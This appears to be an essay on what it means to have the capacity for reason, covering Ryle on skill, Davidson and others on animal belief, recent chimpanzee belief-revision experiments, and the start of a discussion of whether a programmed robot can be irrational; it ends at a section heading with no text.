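Ryle argues that a skill is not just a complicated habit, although people acquire both by practice. In a mere habit each performance copies the one before, whereas in a skill each performance can change the next. Most adults walk along a pavement out of habit, without minding their steps. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark and in a high wind is still learning how to walk in those conditions, because she tests each foothold, tries not to repeat a mistake and keeps using a trick that works.

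Teachers produce habits and capacities in different ways. An army instructor drills recruits in handling a rifle on parade by making them repeat the same motions until they can do them without thinking. He cannot teach map-reading this way, because the next map will show different ground. He has to set examples, criticise the recruits' attempts and get them to use their own judgment. Training usually includes a good deal of drill, but as a means of developing that judgment.

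A skill can become effortless without turning back into a habit. *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance* (Bäckström and Gustafsson, 2017) quotes a 1962 lecture, *A Rational Animal*, in which Ryle says that people can come to exercise painfully acquired capacities without any hesitation or labour. A good tennis player has no time to reflect between strokes, but he is thinking in the sense that he applies what he has learned to shots he has never faced before. Most everyday reasoning is likewise quick and silent. The careful investor who at once distrusts a salesman on commission is reasoning, even if he never lays out his argument.

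### Meeting a standard and applying it

Ryle observes that we do not call a well-regulated clock intelligent for keeping good time, or a well-drilled circus seal intelligent for performing its tricks flawlessly. We credit the clockmaker and the trainer. "To be intelligent is not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them," he writes. Likewise, a parrot that squawks "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated the premises has said what follows from them without inferring it.

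Ryle argues that people can apply a standard without first calling the rule to mind and then obeying it. He calls the view that they must do so the intellectualist legend, and argues that it leads to an infinite regress. On that view, a man about to swim out to someone who is drowning must first think of a suitable rule. He has to pick a rule about rescue rather than a recipe or a law of logic, and he has to see how it fits the waves and the distance. He can do both well or badly. If doing them well required him to consult further rules, he would need yet more rules for choosing and fitting those, and so on without end, so he could never begin the rescue.

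People reasoned long before anyone wrote down the rules of reasoning. Aristotle was the first to extract these rules, from arguments that he and others were already having. Similarly, a boy can learn chess by watching which moves other players allow. Even if he cannot state a single rule, we say he knows the game when he normally makes permitted moves, avoids forbidden ones and protests when his opponent cheats.

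If applying a standard is not an extra act of thought, we need another way to say how it differs from merely meeting one. Ryle uses the example of a bird flying south, which we describe as migrating. This description tells us what kind of flight it is, explains it by the way such birds live, and lets us predict what the bird will do next, but it does not report a second event alongside the flight. Ryle calls such descriptions "mongrel categorical" statements because we use them both to report an event and to say what would happen in other conditions.

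A soldier fixes his bayonet because the sergeant has ordered it. Here too only one thing is going on, with no separate inner act of obeying. His action counts as obeying because he would have done something else if the order had been different, and because he would mention the order if asked why he did it. If he had not heard the order and had fixed his bayonet for fun at the right moment, he would have made the same movements without obeying.

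Ryle's minimal account of how the soldier differs from the migrating bird is that the soldier has learned some lessons and not forgotten them, while the bird never learned to fly south in the autumn. The example suits species that inherit their routes, but cranes learn theirs partly by following older birds, so the word "migrating" doesn't show how much a particular bird has learned. Ryle says that the line between instinctive and rational behaviour is blurred, and compares it to the boundary between the suburbs and the country.

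### Signs of an intelligent capacity

Ryle gives no official list of tests, but one can draw four signs from his examples. Someone with an intelligent capacity

1. detects and corrects her own lapses,
2. improves on her successes,
3. carries a lesson over to new cases, and
4. can criticise and teach other people.

Ryle's example of the marksman illustrates all four. To find out whether a soldier hit the bull's eye by luck, we watch whether his shots get closer after a miss, whether he still hits the target when the wind rises or the range changes, and whether he gives his neighbour sensible advice. Ryle thinks that no single sign is decisive, but that a modest number of different ones usually settles the matter beyond reasonable doubt. Not every sign is necessary, either. Bäckström and Gustafsson mention a pianist who has lost her arms but can still teach, so we may still say that she knows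 how to play.

Suppose we ask for 7 × 8. A small child has learned the seven times table like a rhyme, so he recites it from "one seven is seven" until he gets to 56. A pocket calculator displays 56. A competent adult, who is tiling a bathroom and thinking about lunch, says 54. She lays out 54 tiles for seven rows of eight and finds she is two short.

| Sign | Child reciting the table | Pocket calculator | Adult who says 54 |
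|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects lapses | Can only start the rhyme again | Displays a wrong total like any other if a circuit is damaged | Reasons that seven sevens are 49, so one more seven makes 56 |
| Improves on successes | Recites the rhyme faster | Works exactly as before | Remembers the answer by the sequence 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Carries the lesson to new cases | Cannot say how many tiles fill seven rows of eight | Multiplies new numbers, once someone has entered them | Works out tiles, chairs or weekly wages |
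| Criticises and teaches | Objects only if someone gets the rhyme wrong | Does neither | Shows the child why 54 must be wrong |

The adult is the only one of the three who clearly has the capacity, although she alone gives the wrong answer. Her 54 is a performance error, which she corrects by paying attention. Ryle has a similar test for the child. He says that a boy who can only recite his tables in order has only begun to learn them. The boy must also be able to answer questions out of order and say, for example, how many toes are in a room with six people.

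The calculator can multiply two eight-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before, which the child cannot do and the adult would find tedious. But a person has to recognize that a question about toes or tiles calls for multiplication, and then press the keys. Ryle says that learning prepares a person for varied demands "within certain ranges", but he does not say how wide those ranges must be. The third sign is therefore a matter of degree, and a machine's success with new examples of one kind of problem is weaker evidence than success with problems of a different kind.

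Many calculators also display an error message when someone tries to divide by zero. This looks a little like the first sign, but the calculator is rejecting an input that its makers programmed it to reject, not discovering a mistake of its own.

In *A Rational Animal*, Ryle applied the connection between competence and failure to the human species. As Bäckström and Gustafsson report, he took calling man a rational animal to mean that human beings sometimes succeed and sometimes fail in undertakings in which other animals "cannot even fail", not that they have some special excellence. This is the answer to Russell that people associate with Flew, and Ryle's account of capacities supports it by explaining what is special about failing. The adult failed to multiply 7 by 8, but her cat did not fail, because it cannot multiply at all.

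### The infant, the sleeping scholar and the scholar at work

The child in the example cannot multiply yet, but he can learn to. People sometimes say that he has the capacity to multiply and sometimes that he lacks it. Aristotle resolved this ambiguity by distinguishing three ways of being a knower, in a passage of *On the Soul* quoted in *Gilbert Ryle as a Fidgetty Cook Wilsonian* (Longworth, 2025). A human being is a knower by belonging to a kind that can acquire knowledge. Someone who has learned grammar is a knower because he can think about it whenever he wishes, if nothing external prevents him. Someone who is thinking about grammar now is a knower in the fullest sense.

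An infant, a sleeping scholar and a scholar at work illustrate the three stages. Ryle gives a nearly parallel example about swimming. Richard Roe can swim in the sense that he is able to learn, while John Doe can swim because he has learned and not forgotten. Between them Ryle adds a beginner who has understood the lessons but can manage a few strokes only if he concentrates fully.

"Capable of rationality" should mean what it means for the sleeping scholar, who has the power to reason although he is not using it. If only the scholar at work counted as rational, people would stop being rational animals whenever they slept. The sense in which an infant is capable of rationality is too weak for the argument about irrationality. A newborn does not see through horoscopes, but nobody would call it irrational, because it does not yet have a power of reasoning to misuse. The premise that only something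 with a power can fail in using it is therefore about powers that a being already has.

Infants have the capacity for reason only in the sense that they can develop the power to reason. Feser's traditional claim that human beings have the capacity for reason by nature still needs this sense, because it has to include infants. When someone says that a being has the capacity for reason, it helps to ask whether she means that the being already has the power or only that it can develop it.

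Whether something has the capacity to reason also depends on what must happen before it can reason. Aristotle says in the *Metaphysics* that earth is not yet potentially a statue, because it must first become bronze. By the same standard, a crate of electronic parts that engineers could build into a reasoning machine would not have even the infant's capacity, because the parts would first have to become something else, whereas the infant learns by growing up as the kind of thing it already is.

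A person can also be at different stages in different subjects. The child reciting his table is like the infant in multiplication, but he may be perfectly able to argue about whose turn it is.

Aristotle held that to explain a power, one must first say what its exercise is, so to explain the power to reason, one must first say what reasoning is. Longworth traces how Ryle moved away from this model in the case of knowledge. Until about 1945, Ryle largely agreed with an earlier Oxford philosopher, John Cook Wilson, who thought that someone who knows a fact has a capacity for one particular conscious act, apprehending the fact. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle denied that there is any such act and held that people show their knowledge of a fact in many different kinds of activity. Longworth does not find the reasons Ryle gives there compelling.

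This disagreement affects how much the four signs can prove. If reasoning has a central act, such as grasping that one thing follows from another, then correcting mistakes and teaching are evidence of that act, and something might conceivably produce all the evidence without it. If Ryle is right, there is no further act to look for behind a wide enough range of intelligent performances. So people who agree about everything a machine can do could still disagree about whether it reasons.

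### Powers that work in opposite directions

Aristotle's *Metaphysics* also explains why a doctor's knowledge can produce disease as well as health, while heat can only heat. To know what health is, a doctor must also know what it is to lack it, so he can use the same knowledge to cure a patient or to make the patient ill. Aristotle says that the doctor's desire or choice, not his knowledge, determines which he does. Fire burns any flammable thing it meets, so nothing like desire or choice is needed.

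This differs from the adult's slip. A doctor who uses his knowledge correctly to poison a patient has made no medical mistake, whereas the adult did not choose to say 54. She could say it deliberately, for instance to see whether the child would notice, but then she would have to know that the answer was 56. Ryle's remark that miscalculating is a liability applies to the slip, and Aristotle's point applies to the deliberate falsehood.

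The horoscope reader falls somewhere between the poisoner, who decides to kill, and someone who merely loses count. When her friend shows her the column's record, she replies that this month's column has a new author. She is using ingenuity to protect a belief she likes, though she has not decided to deceive herself.

Aristotle's claim fits actions better than beliefs. Someone who can work out how to help a neighbour can also work out how to harm him, and can choose between the two. But people cannot choose to believe whatever they like, as Percival's example of the moon and the cheese shows. If every rational power required the ability to choose either way, the ability to form beliefs for reasons would not be a rational power. It is safer to treat two-way control as a mark of rational action than as part of the definition of reason in general.

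### Does skill depend on knowing facts?

The philosopher Jason Stanley defends a form of intellectualism against Ryle in *Know How* (2011). As Bäckström and Gustafsson report, he holds that an action is intelligent because knowledge of facts guides it. Someone who opens a door by turning the knob knows that turning the knob will open it, though she does not recite this to herself. Stanley thinks Ryle's regress threatens only a theory on which people recite such facts before they act. If knowledge can guide an action without being recited, there is no earlier act of consideration to start the regress.

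Bäckström and Gustafsson reply that Stanley misquotes the passage he relies on. Ryle says that people commonly express "this point" by saying that an intelligent agent thinks what he is doing while he does it. "This point" is Ryle's own claim that intelligent people apply standards and do not merely meet them. Stanley replaces "this point" with "the intellectualist point", which makes Ryle seem to reject the ordinary idea that skilled people think about what they are doing. Ryle accepts that idea and denies only that the thinking is a separate process behind the action.

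They also argue that the regress does not depend on recitation. Whether or not a person says a general fact aloud, she has to select it from everything else she knows and fit it to the case in front of her. She can do this sensibly or stupidly, and she would also have to select and fit any further fact about how to do it.

The correction of the quotation is convincing. The argument about the regress shows that a stock of facts is not enough for intelligence. But Bäckström and Gustafsson do not claim to refute Stanley's own theory of skill, and they agree that skill and knowledge of facts usually go together. The four signs do not depend on whether Stanley is right. If the woman tiling her bathroom multiplies by drawing on facts about numbers, she will still notice that 54 is wrong, correct it and be able to explain the mistake.

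### Was Ryle a behaviourist?

Stanley also revives the old charge that Ryle identifies each mental capacity with a very long list of dispositions to make physical movements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* describes a milder and more common version, in which Ryle wanted to translate every statement about the mind into statements about what a person would do in various circumstances.

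Translating statements about what a person can do into statements about what she will do would not work. Suppose we say that if a woman can multiply, she will answer "56" when someone asks her for 7 × 8. She may not give that answer if she misheard the question, wants to tease the questioner or believes the question is a trick. We can add these exceptions to the translation, but there is no end to them, and some use words for states of mind, such as "wants" and "believes", which the translation was supposed to replace.

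The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Ryle never proposed the translation. He was reminding readers that we can often settle whether someone is vain or knows French by considering what she says and does, which would be impossible if her mind were a sealed chamber. The book supports this reply. Ryle accepts that people do sums silently, have tunes running in their heads and imagine things that nobody else can observe. He also writes that a clown who trips on purpose may move exactly as a clumsy man does. The audience admires the clown's skill, which a list of his movements would leave out. Dougherty notes in *Gilbert Ryle*, an annotated guide to Ryle's writings, that Ryle looks for an account that avoids both dualism and behaviourism in his late essays on thinking.

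According to Bäckström and Gustafsson, a clown's skilled trip and a clumsy person's trip belong to different categories, and skill is not a more complicated kind of automatic response. We can ask the clown who taught him to fall like that and whether it was hard to learn, but these questions make no sense about a blink. Ryle seems to say that every skilled person has learned the skill. A born clown who tripped perfectly at his first attempt would be a counterexample, since he would be no less skilful for not having learned. Bäckström and Gustafsson reply that we can still sensibly ask how he learned, even if the answer is that he never had to.

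They admit that their account is circular, because the kind of learning they have in mind already involves judgment and self-criticism. The circularity does no harm if the aim is to show how a group of concepts fit together, but it is more of a problem in a disputed case. Two people who disagree about whether a machine has a skill are likely to disagree about whether it makes sense to ask how the machine learned it, except in the loose sense in which a seal learns a trick. They would do better to start with the four signs, which they can look for without first agreeing on whether the machine has a skill.

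### Can one define a capacity by what would happen if one tried?

A simpler definition would be that a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. G. E. Moore suggested a similar analysis in *Ethics* (1912), with choosing in place of trying, to explain how people could have acted differently. In the tiles example, the simpler definition correctly implies that the adult could have said 56, because she would have said it if she had tried to get the sum right.

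J. L. Austin, a colleague of Ryle's at Oxford, raised a difficulty in *Ifs and Cans* (1956) for the view that "he could have" means "he would have if he had tried". A golfer misses a very short putt and is annoyed with himself because he could have holed it. He did try, so on this view his miss would prove that he couldn't have holed it, but one miss does not prove this about a good golfer.

The natural revision is to say that he would usually succeed if he tried. Ryle says something close to this when he writes that a person who can solve anagrams will succeed reasonably often without the help of luck. But how often is reasonable depends on the task. A footballer who scores from one free kick in four is very good at free kicks, while someone who gets one multiplication in four right cannot multiply. The definition also has to exclude attempts made when the person is drunk, exhausted or terrified.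 We might restrict it to normal conditions, but it is hard to define those except as conditions that do not interfere with the capacity, which makes the definition circular.

Keith Lehrer found the opposite problem in 1968. His example is a man with such a horror of red sweets that he cannot bring himself to reach for one. His arm works, so he would succeed if he tried. The definition therefore implies that he can take a sweet, but it seems that he can't, because he is unable to try. Adding that he must also be able to try does not help much, because we would then need to define that ability too.

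We can't explain the capacity for reason to someone who has no idea of it by saying what would happen if a person tried to reason, because trying to reason already involves reasoning. For example, to try to judge a horoscope fairly, a reader must see that the column's record of past predictions matters and that her wish for money does not.

One can give up the definition and still use trying as a test, as Flew's man with the paralysed arm does. If the horoscope reader goes through a year of old columns and correctly works out how many predictions came true, her friend has good evidence that she could have done so before she moved her savings. If she refuses to look, her friend learns less, because she may be unable to weigh the evidence or only unwilling to face it.

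## Are chimpanzees rational, irrational or neither?

We can't ask a chimpanzee to reconsider its beliefs, as a friend could ask the horoscope reader to do by showing her a year of old columns. Many philosophers have thought that asking would be pointless because chimpanzees are non-rational. In *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, Melis and Monsó (2023) list Aristotle, Aquinas, Descartes and Kant among those who held that rationality sets humans apart, and they think this view still dominates philosophy. On this view, a chimpanzee that looks for a banana in the wrong box is mistaken but not irrational, because it has no power of reason to misuse.

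### Can a creature without language have beliefs?

In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson gave a well-known argument for the traditional verdict. He counts a creature as rational if it has propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is so. A creature with very confused beliefs still qualifies, so this is close to the capacity sense of "rational". A week-old infant and a snail do not qualify, although the infant probably will later. Whether a chimpanzee is rational then depends on whether it has any beliefs.

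It is natural to think that animals do have beliefs. Davidson discusses a story by the American philosopher Norman Malcolm about a dog chasing a cat. The cat runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see this, puts its paws on the oak's trunk and barks up into the branches. Most people would say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. Davidson asks exactly which belief this is. The oak may also be the oldest tree in sight, and the tree the cat climbed last time. A person could believe that the cat is in the oak without believing that it is in the oldest tree in sight, and we could ask her whether she believed both. Nothing the dog does seems to settle how it thinks of the tree.

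This difficulty may show only that we cannot put the dog's belief precisely into English. As Melis and Monsó point out, an animal's concepts need not match the ones we use to describe its thoughts. Davidson's main argument is more general:

1. A creature has propositional attitudes only if it has beliefs.
2. It has beliefs only if it has the concept of a belief, which includes understanding that a belief can be false.
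3. It has that concept only if it has a language in which it communicates with others.
4. Chimpanzees have no such language.
5. Therefore, chimpanzees have no propositional attitudes and are not rational.

He supports the second premise with an example about surprise. A man believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. To be surprised, and not merely startled, he has to notice that his belief was wrong.

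The third premise depends on what Davidson calls triangulation, in which two creatures react to the same thing and to each other's reactions. Florida State University's *Donald Davidson*, a summary for students, illustrates it with two monkeys that scream whenever they see a lion. In poor light, one of them reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other can compare this reaction with the lion, which gives it an example of a wrong response. A monkey living alone might make the same mistake, but it would have nothing to compare its reaction with. Davidson admitted that he did not know how to prove that communication is the only source of the idea of objective truth, but he could not think of another.

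Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, replies that "the concept of belief" can mean several things. In a demanding sense, a creature has the concept only if it understands that others can have false beliefs. This makes the second premise hard to accept, since many three-year-olds fail the standard tests of this understanding but plainly have beliefs. In a weaker sense, a creature has the concept if it can distinguish how things are from how it took them to be. This makes the third premise doubtful, because some animals seem to make this distinction without language. Roskies concludes that the premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning between them, which makes the argument invalid.

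Chimpanzees may be among the animals that make the weaker distinction. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) had chimpanzees search for food under one of two cups. Once an animal had chosen, the researchers offered it a smaller but certain reward in place of whatever was under its cup. The chimpanzees accepted this offer more often if they had not seen where the food went, as if they knew that a guess could be wrong. An animal might feel unsure without having any thoughts about its own beliefs, so the experiment does not refute Davidson's second premise, but it makes it less plausible that only a speaker can allow for being wrong.

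The philosopher Jonathan Bennett reached a more limited conclusion in *Rationality* (1964). In *Preface of second edition of Rationality*, Bennett (1986) recalls being stumped by the question of why an amoeba that oozes away from a drop of acid does not show that it thinks there is acid there. He decided that a creature without language can have some beliefs, but not general beliefs or beliefs about the past, because its behaviour could not reveal them. On this account, a chimpanzee could believe that there is food in this box now, but not that there was food in it yesterday or that boxes that rattle usually contain food.

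Bennett used "rationality" as a label for whatever makes the human mind different in kind from the minds of other animals on earth. By this definition chimpanzees are not rational, but they may still believe some things for reasons. In 1976 he retracted his argument's claim that general beliefs and beliefs about the past need language, but ten years later he thought the retraction had been too hasty.

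### The digger-wasp problem

Even if chimpanzees have beliefs, it is hard to show that one is irrational. Suppose a chimpanzee hears a keeper drop nuts into a red box but goes to the blue box, where it found nuts yesterday. It may have trusted its memory more than its ears, or it may have avoided the red box because a bigger male was sitting nearby. An observer who looks long enough can usually find an explanation that makes the choice sensible, and a biologist who always looks for a hidden constraint will never find an irrational animal. De Sousa raised this problem about Dawkins's digger wasps.

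De Sousa's discussion of superstition makes the problem worse. In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner showed that pigeons can pick up chance associations, much as a gambler comes to trust a lucky hat. De Sousa argues that every creature that learns from experience runs this risk. One that is quick to connect events will sometimes see connections that aren't there, while one that is slow will miss real ones. Natural selection presumably gave each species a balance that suited its surroundings. A superstitious pigeon may therefore be using a good method of learning but getting an unlucky result.

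An animal's successes can also mislead an observer. Starlings walk to food that is very close and fly to food further away, which roughly maximises the energy they gain. Some researchers call such behaviour rational because it serves a goal efficiently. Melis and Monsó object that a digestive system could be rational by this standard, and that plants would be too if only success in survival mattered. We need evidence that the animal itself is responding to reasons, not only that its behaviour succeeds.

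Experiments can help with both difficulties. A researcher who controls what the animal sees and hears knows much of the evidence it has. She can then change one piece of that evidence, keep everything else the same, and see whether the animal's choice changes as a good reason would require.

### Responding to evidence and reflecting on it

Melis and Monsó distinguish two ways of responding to evidence. A thirsty gazelle reaches a waterhole, sees no predators and comes to believe that it is safe to drink. When it hears a rustle in the bushes, it changes its mind and runs. This is unreflective responsiveness, because the gazelle treats the rustle as a reason to believe that it is in danger without having to think of the rustle as a reason.

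Reflective responsiveness requires more. Following the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, Melis and Monsó say that a reflective thinker identifies something as evidence and assesses how well it supports a belief. People often do this when they answer "Why do you think so?" A man who expects the unions to call off a rail strike may say that he heard on the radio that employers had met the workers' demands. He has picked out the relevant fact and understands how it bears on the strike. Many philosophers think that only a creature with language can do this, so they would accept that the gazelle changes its mind but still call it non-rational.

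Melis and Monsó suggest testing for reflection in animals that cannot answer questions by looking at how the animals respond to defeaters, or information that removes the justification for a belief. Suppose you believe a colleague is in her office because her light is on. If you then see her at the bus stop, you have an overriding defeater, a reason to believe she is not in her office. If you learn instead that a timer controls the light, you have an undermining defeater. The light no longer gives you a reason to think she is there, but you have no new reason to think she is elsewhere.

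The rustle is an overriding defeater for the gazelle. Responding to an undermining defeater seems to require more, because it bears on the question only through other evidence. The timer is relevant to your colleague only if you connect it with the light. Melis and Monsó argue that to respond properly to the thought that a source is unreliable, one has to identify what comes from it as evidence and judge that this evidence is likely to mislead. These are Korsgaard's two features, and it isn't obvious that either requires words.

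Some earlier experiments pointed in this direction. In 1988 Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth repeatedly played vervet monkeys a recording of one individual's call announcing another group of monkeys, when no other group was there. The listeners soon paid little attention to it. They also quickly dismissed the same individual's call signalling a fight with another group, which suggests that they had come to distrust the caller rather than just grown bored with one sound. But the result was not clear-cut, because they still paid some attention to the second call. Cheney and Seyfarth were studying what the calls mean to monkeys, and Melis and Monsó knew of no published study that had set out to test whether animals respond to undermining defeaters.

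### The belief-revision experiments

Two years later the psychologist Hanna Schleihauf and her colleagues published one in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025), in the journal *Science*. They ran five experiments with chimpanzees at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda. The groups had 15 to 23 animals, according to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?*

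In the basic set-up, a researcher hid food in one of two boxes, gave the chimpanzee a clue and let it choose a box. The researcher then gave it a clue that pointed to the other box and let it choose again. According to Utrecht University's *Not only humans, but chimpanzees too are rational*, a strong clue might be seeing what was inside a box, and a weak clue was hearing something move when the researcher shook it. Some trials began with the strong clue and others with the weak one.

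Presenting the stronger clue first in some trials and second in others distinguishes three ways a chimpanzee might choose between the boxes. A chimpanzee that always followed the latest clue would switch boxes in both kinds of trial, and one that always stuck to its first choice would never switch. A chimpanzee that weighed the clues would switch only when the second was stronger.

The chimpanzees came close to the third pattern. The conference abstract *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026) gives figures for what appear to be three of the five experiments. In the first two, 15 chimpanzees were significantly more likely to switch when the weak clue came first (χ² = 14.03 and 20.52, both p < .001). This p-value means that if the order made no difference, a result at least this large would occur less than once in a thousand times.

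In the defeater experiment, each of 22 chimpanzees first chose a box because it had seen food through blurry glass or heard a rattle. The experimenter then revealed something that either discredited the clue or left it intact.

| First clue | What the experimenter revealed | Effect on the clue |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of food through blurry glass | A screen with a picture of an apple glued to it | Discredits it |
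| Sight of food through blurry glass | A fully transparent screen | Leaves it intact |
| Rattling sound | A stone | Discredits it |
| Rattling sound | A leaf | Leaves it intact |

The chimpanzees were more likely to switch to the other box after the picture or the stone than after the transparent screen or the leaf (χ² = 16.27, p < .001). The researchers found no sign that this effect differed in size between sight and hearing (χ² = 0.11, p = .743). The University of St Andrews' *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs* explains that when the strong clue failed, the animals turned to the next strongest evidence.

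*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* also includes a social experiment, in which twenty-two chimpanzees chose one of two boxes, with or without evidence, and then watched a competitor choose the other. They could tell whether the competitor had seen evidence, even when they could not see it themselves. They changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they had it. This result is much weaker than the others (z = 2.02, p = .043), and it would be unwise to rely on it until someone repeats the experiment.

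### Do the chimpanzees think about their evidence?

In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Jan Engelmann, who co-wrote the study, says it is very hard to explain the results without "some notion of reflection". But the first two experiments can be explained without reflection. A chimpanzee that trusts its eyes more than its ears would behave the same way without thinking of what it sees or hears as evidence, much as the gazelle lets the rustle outweigh the quiet.

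The defeater experiment is harder to explain so simply. The chimpanzees were more likely to switch after seeing the stone than after seeing the leaf, although both objects showed that the box held something other than food. Of the two, only the stone could have made the rattle. To respond as they did, the animals apparently had to connect the stone with the sound they had heard earlier.

A sceptic can still say that the chimpanzees were thinking about stones and noises, not about evidence. The thought "the stone made that noise" is enough to remove the reason for expecting food, and it contains no judgment about whether a noise is good evidence. Bennett proposed that whether we should credit an animal with a thought involving a concept depends partly on whether we need that concept to describe the pattern in its behaviour. We could describe the chimpanzees as tending to switch when something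 other than food had caused what they saw or heard, which requires the concept of a cause but not the concept of evidence.

This reply counts against Engelmann's claim about reflection, but it doesn't show that the chimpanzees are non-rational. Suppose a mechanic hears a knocking sound and suspects the engine, then finds a loose bottle in the boot and stops suspecting it. She has changed her mind for a good reason, even if she didn't think about the quality of her evidence. If rationality always required explicit thoughts about evidence, much ordinary human reasoning wouldn't count as rational.

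The psychologist Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in the study, agrees with Engelmann that the chimpanzees reflect, but he told Scientific American that it is unclear how an animal without language could represent a thought such as "I hear rattling, so there's probably an apple in the box". The chimpanzees may think mainly in pictures. This would matter a great deal to Davidson, who held that a rational creature must have attitudes towards something that can be true or false. It would matter less to the question of whether the animal's choices depend on its reasons.

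The evidence is also narrow. All the chimpanzees lived in one sanctuary, and every task was about finding food. They corrected their choices and coped with both sights and sounds, which are two signs of an intelligent capacity that one can draw from Ryle. But no task required them to criticise or teach another animal.

The results also do not show that animals in general respond to undermining defeaters. In *Nonverbal Rationality?* (2025), Blakey and colleagues tested two-year-old children, dogs and pigs. One person reliably indicated where a reward was, while another was right only half the time. Both people then used a new action to indicate the reward's location. Subjects who had learned to distrust the unreliable person should have been less willing to follow the new action when that person used it. According to *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of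 counterevidence* (2025), neither the children nor the animals made this distinction. The task was probably harder than the one with the stone, because the subjects had to work out over many trials that a person was unreliable.

### What would an irrational chimpanzee do?

If a chimpanzee can change its mind on learning that a stone may have caused the rattle it took as evidence, it can also fail to do so. That failure could be irrational, as human folly is, because the chimpanzee is capable of doing better.

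A wrong choice would not always be irrational. A chimpanzee that was looking away when the stone appeared has no reason to switch. One that saw the stone might suspect that the box also contains an apple, which would make staying sensible. The digger wasp raised the same problem, but here an experimenter can reduce it by checking whether the chimpanzee was watching and whether it usually switches in the same situation. If it was watching, and has shown many times that it treats a stone as a reason to switch, it becomes reasonable to call its failure to switch irrational. The results so far compare how often chimpanzees switched under different conditions, so they do not show that any particular choice was irrational.

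A better candidate comes from tasks in which an animal must point to the smaller of two amounts of food to receive the larger. Melis and Monsó note that chimpanzees are notoriously bad at this and usually need hundreds of trials to learn it. Their failures alone might show only that they don't understand the rule. But in 1995, Sarah Boysen and Gary Berntson tested chimpanzees that had learned to use numerals. The animals kept pointing to the larger amount of sweets and so received the smaller. When numerals replaced the sweets, they did well at pointing to the smaller number, but they went back to their mistake when the sweets returned.

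It looks as though these chimpanzees could follow the rule, but the sight of the sweets prevented them. We would call a person who behaved like this weak-willed. A defender of Dawkins's rule could answer that reaching for the larger amount is nearly always the right policy for a wild chimpanzee. That would explain the impulse, but people also have evolved appetites, and nobody thinks that this makes a dieter who eats the whole cake rational. If the dieter is irrational because she can follow her plan but gives in, it is hard to see why the chimpanzee is merely non-rational.

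### A difference of degree or of kind?

Schleihauf told Popular Science, in *Chimpanzees shock biologists with rational thinking*, that she sees rationality as a continuum. The philosopher Susan Hurley's *Making Sense of Animals* suggests how an animal could have only part of the rationality people have. It may act for reasons of its own in some situations but be unable to carry that reasoning over to others. Its mind would then contain what Hurley calls "islands of practical rationality". On this view, a chimpanzee could be rational about hidden food but non-rational about almost everything that people argue over.

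Other philosophers think that human reason differs in kind. On Feser's traditional version of this view, reason requires grasping abstract concepts, and a chimpanzee could pass the test with the stone without having the concept of a reason. Matthew Boyle and John McDowell argue that reason changes what it is to perceive or want something, rather than adding an ability to a mind otherwise like an animal's. A person can always ask whether what she sees is a good reason to believe something, or whether what she wants is worth having. On their view, the chimpanzee and the mechanic may behave alike while exercising different kinds of ability.

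Schleihauf thinks that chimpanzees lack something important. She told Scientific American that people "give and ask for reasons" and sharpen their beliefs by discussing them. A person who insists that the box contains an apple may have to defend this to someone who has seen the stone. Nobody has shown that chimpanzees do anything similar. Being answerable to others in this way is relevant to the court cases in which judges have refused to treat chimpanzees as legal persons.

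One can accept that this is a difference in kind and still hold that a chimpanzee can be irrational. The horoscope reader can ask whether astrology deserves any trust, and a chimpanzee presumably cannot, so it is non-rational about astrology. But a chimpanzee can ignore a stone that it has learned to take seriously without having any view about astrology or about evidence in general. Anyone who calls this failure non-rational too has to explain why the power that the chimpanzee uses when it gets the answer right is not a power to respond to reasons. Pointing out that human beings can do much more does not explain this.

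## Can a programmed robot be irrational, or only faulty?

A chimpanzee that ignores a stone it has learned to take seriously fails to use a power it has shown before. A robotic vacuum cleaner that drives off a staircase also goes wrong, but it is less clear that it has any power of reason to misuse. Many people would say a programmed robot can be faulty or badly designed but never irrational, because it follows its makers' rules.

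### Three ways to fall downstairs

Suppose the robot cleaner has an infrared light and a detector under its front edge. Floors reflect the light, but hardly any comes back at the top of a staircase, and a rule in the program then makes the robot stop and reverse. Suppose also that the robot drives over the edge anyway.

The sensor may have been broken. If it has jammed so that it always registers a floor, the robot never applies the rule, and the owner needs a new sensor. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) called this an error of functioning, in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how it was designed to.

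Alternatively, the robot may have had a bad rule. Perhaps the programmer wanted it never to run out of power, so she made it drive straight to its charger whenever the battery fell below 20%, whatever the infrared detector registered. The charger is on the far side of the stairwell. Every part works as designed, so a new detector wouldn't help. The programmer has to rewrite the rule because she forgot about the stairs.

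Or the robot may have made a bad decision. In that case, it registered the edge, had what it needed to work out that it would fall, and drove on anyway. The fall would be irrational only if this description were true, and it is hard to say what would make it true.

A false conclusion about the stairs would not be enough to make the robot irrational. Turing calls false conclusions errors of conclusion, and says that a machine can make them only when its output has a meaning. A machine makes one if it types "0 = 1" or generalises wrongly from past cases, as Turing expected any method of learning from experience to do occasionally. The careful investor could also be wrong about a company without being irrational. Similarly, if the robot built a map as it drove, and the map wrongly showed floor where the stairs are, the robot would at most be mistaken.

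The fall would be a bad decision only if the robot had information about the edge that it could use for several purposes, such as planning a detour or slowing down near the stairs. The robot would also need to be able to weigh the danger of falling against whatever drew it forward. It would have to do this successfully most of the time, in new rooms as well as familiar ones, so that the fall was a lapse in an ability it had. A robot whose edge detector only triggers the reverse gear does not meet these conditions.

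### The argument for exclusion

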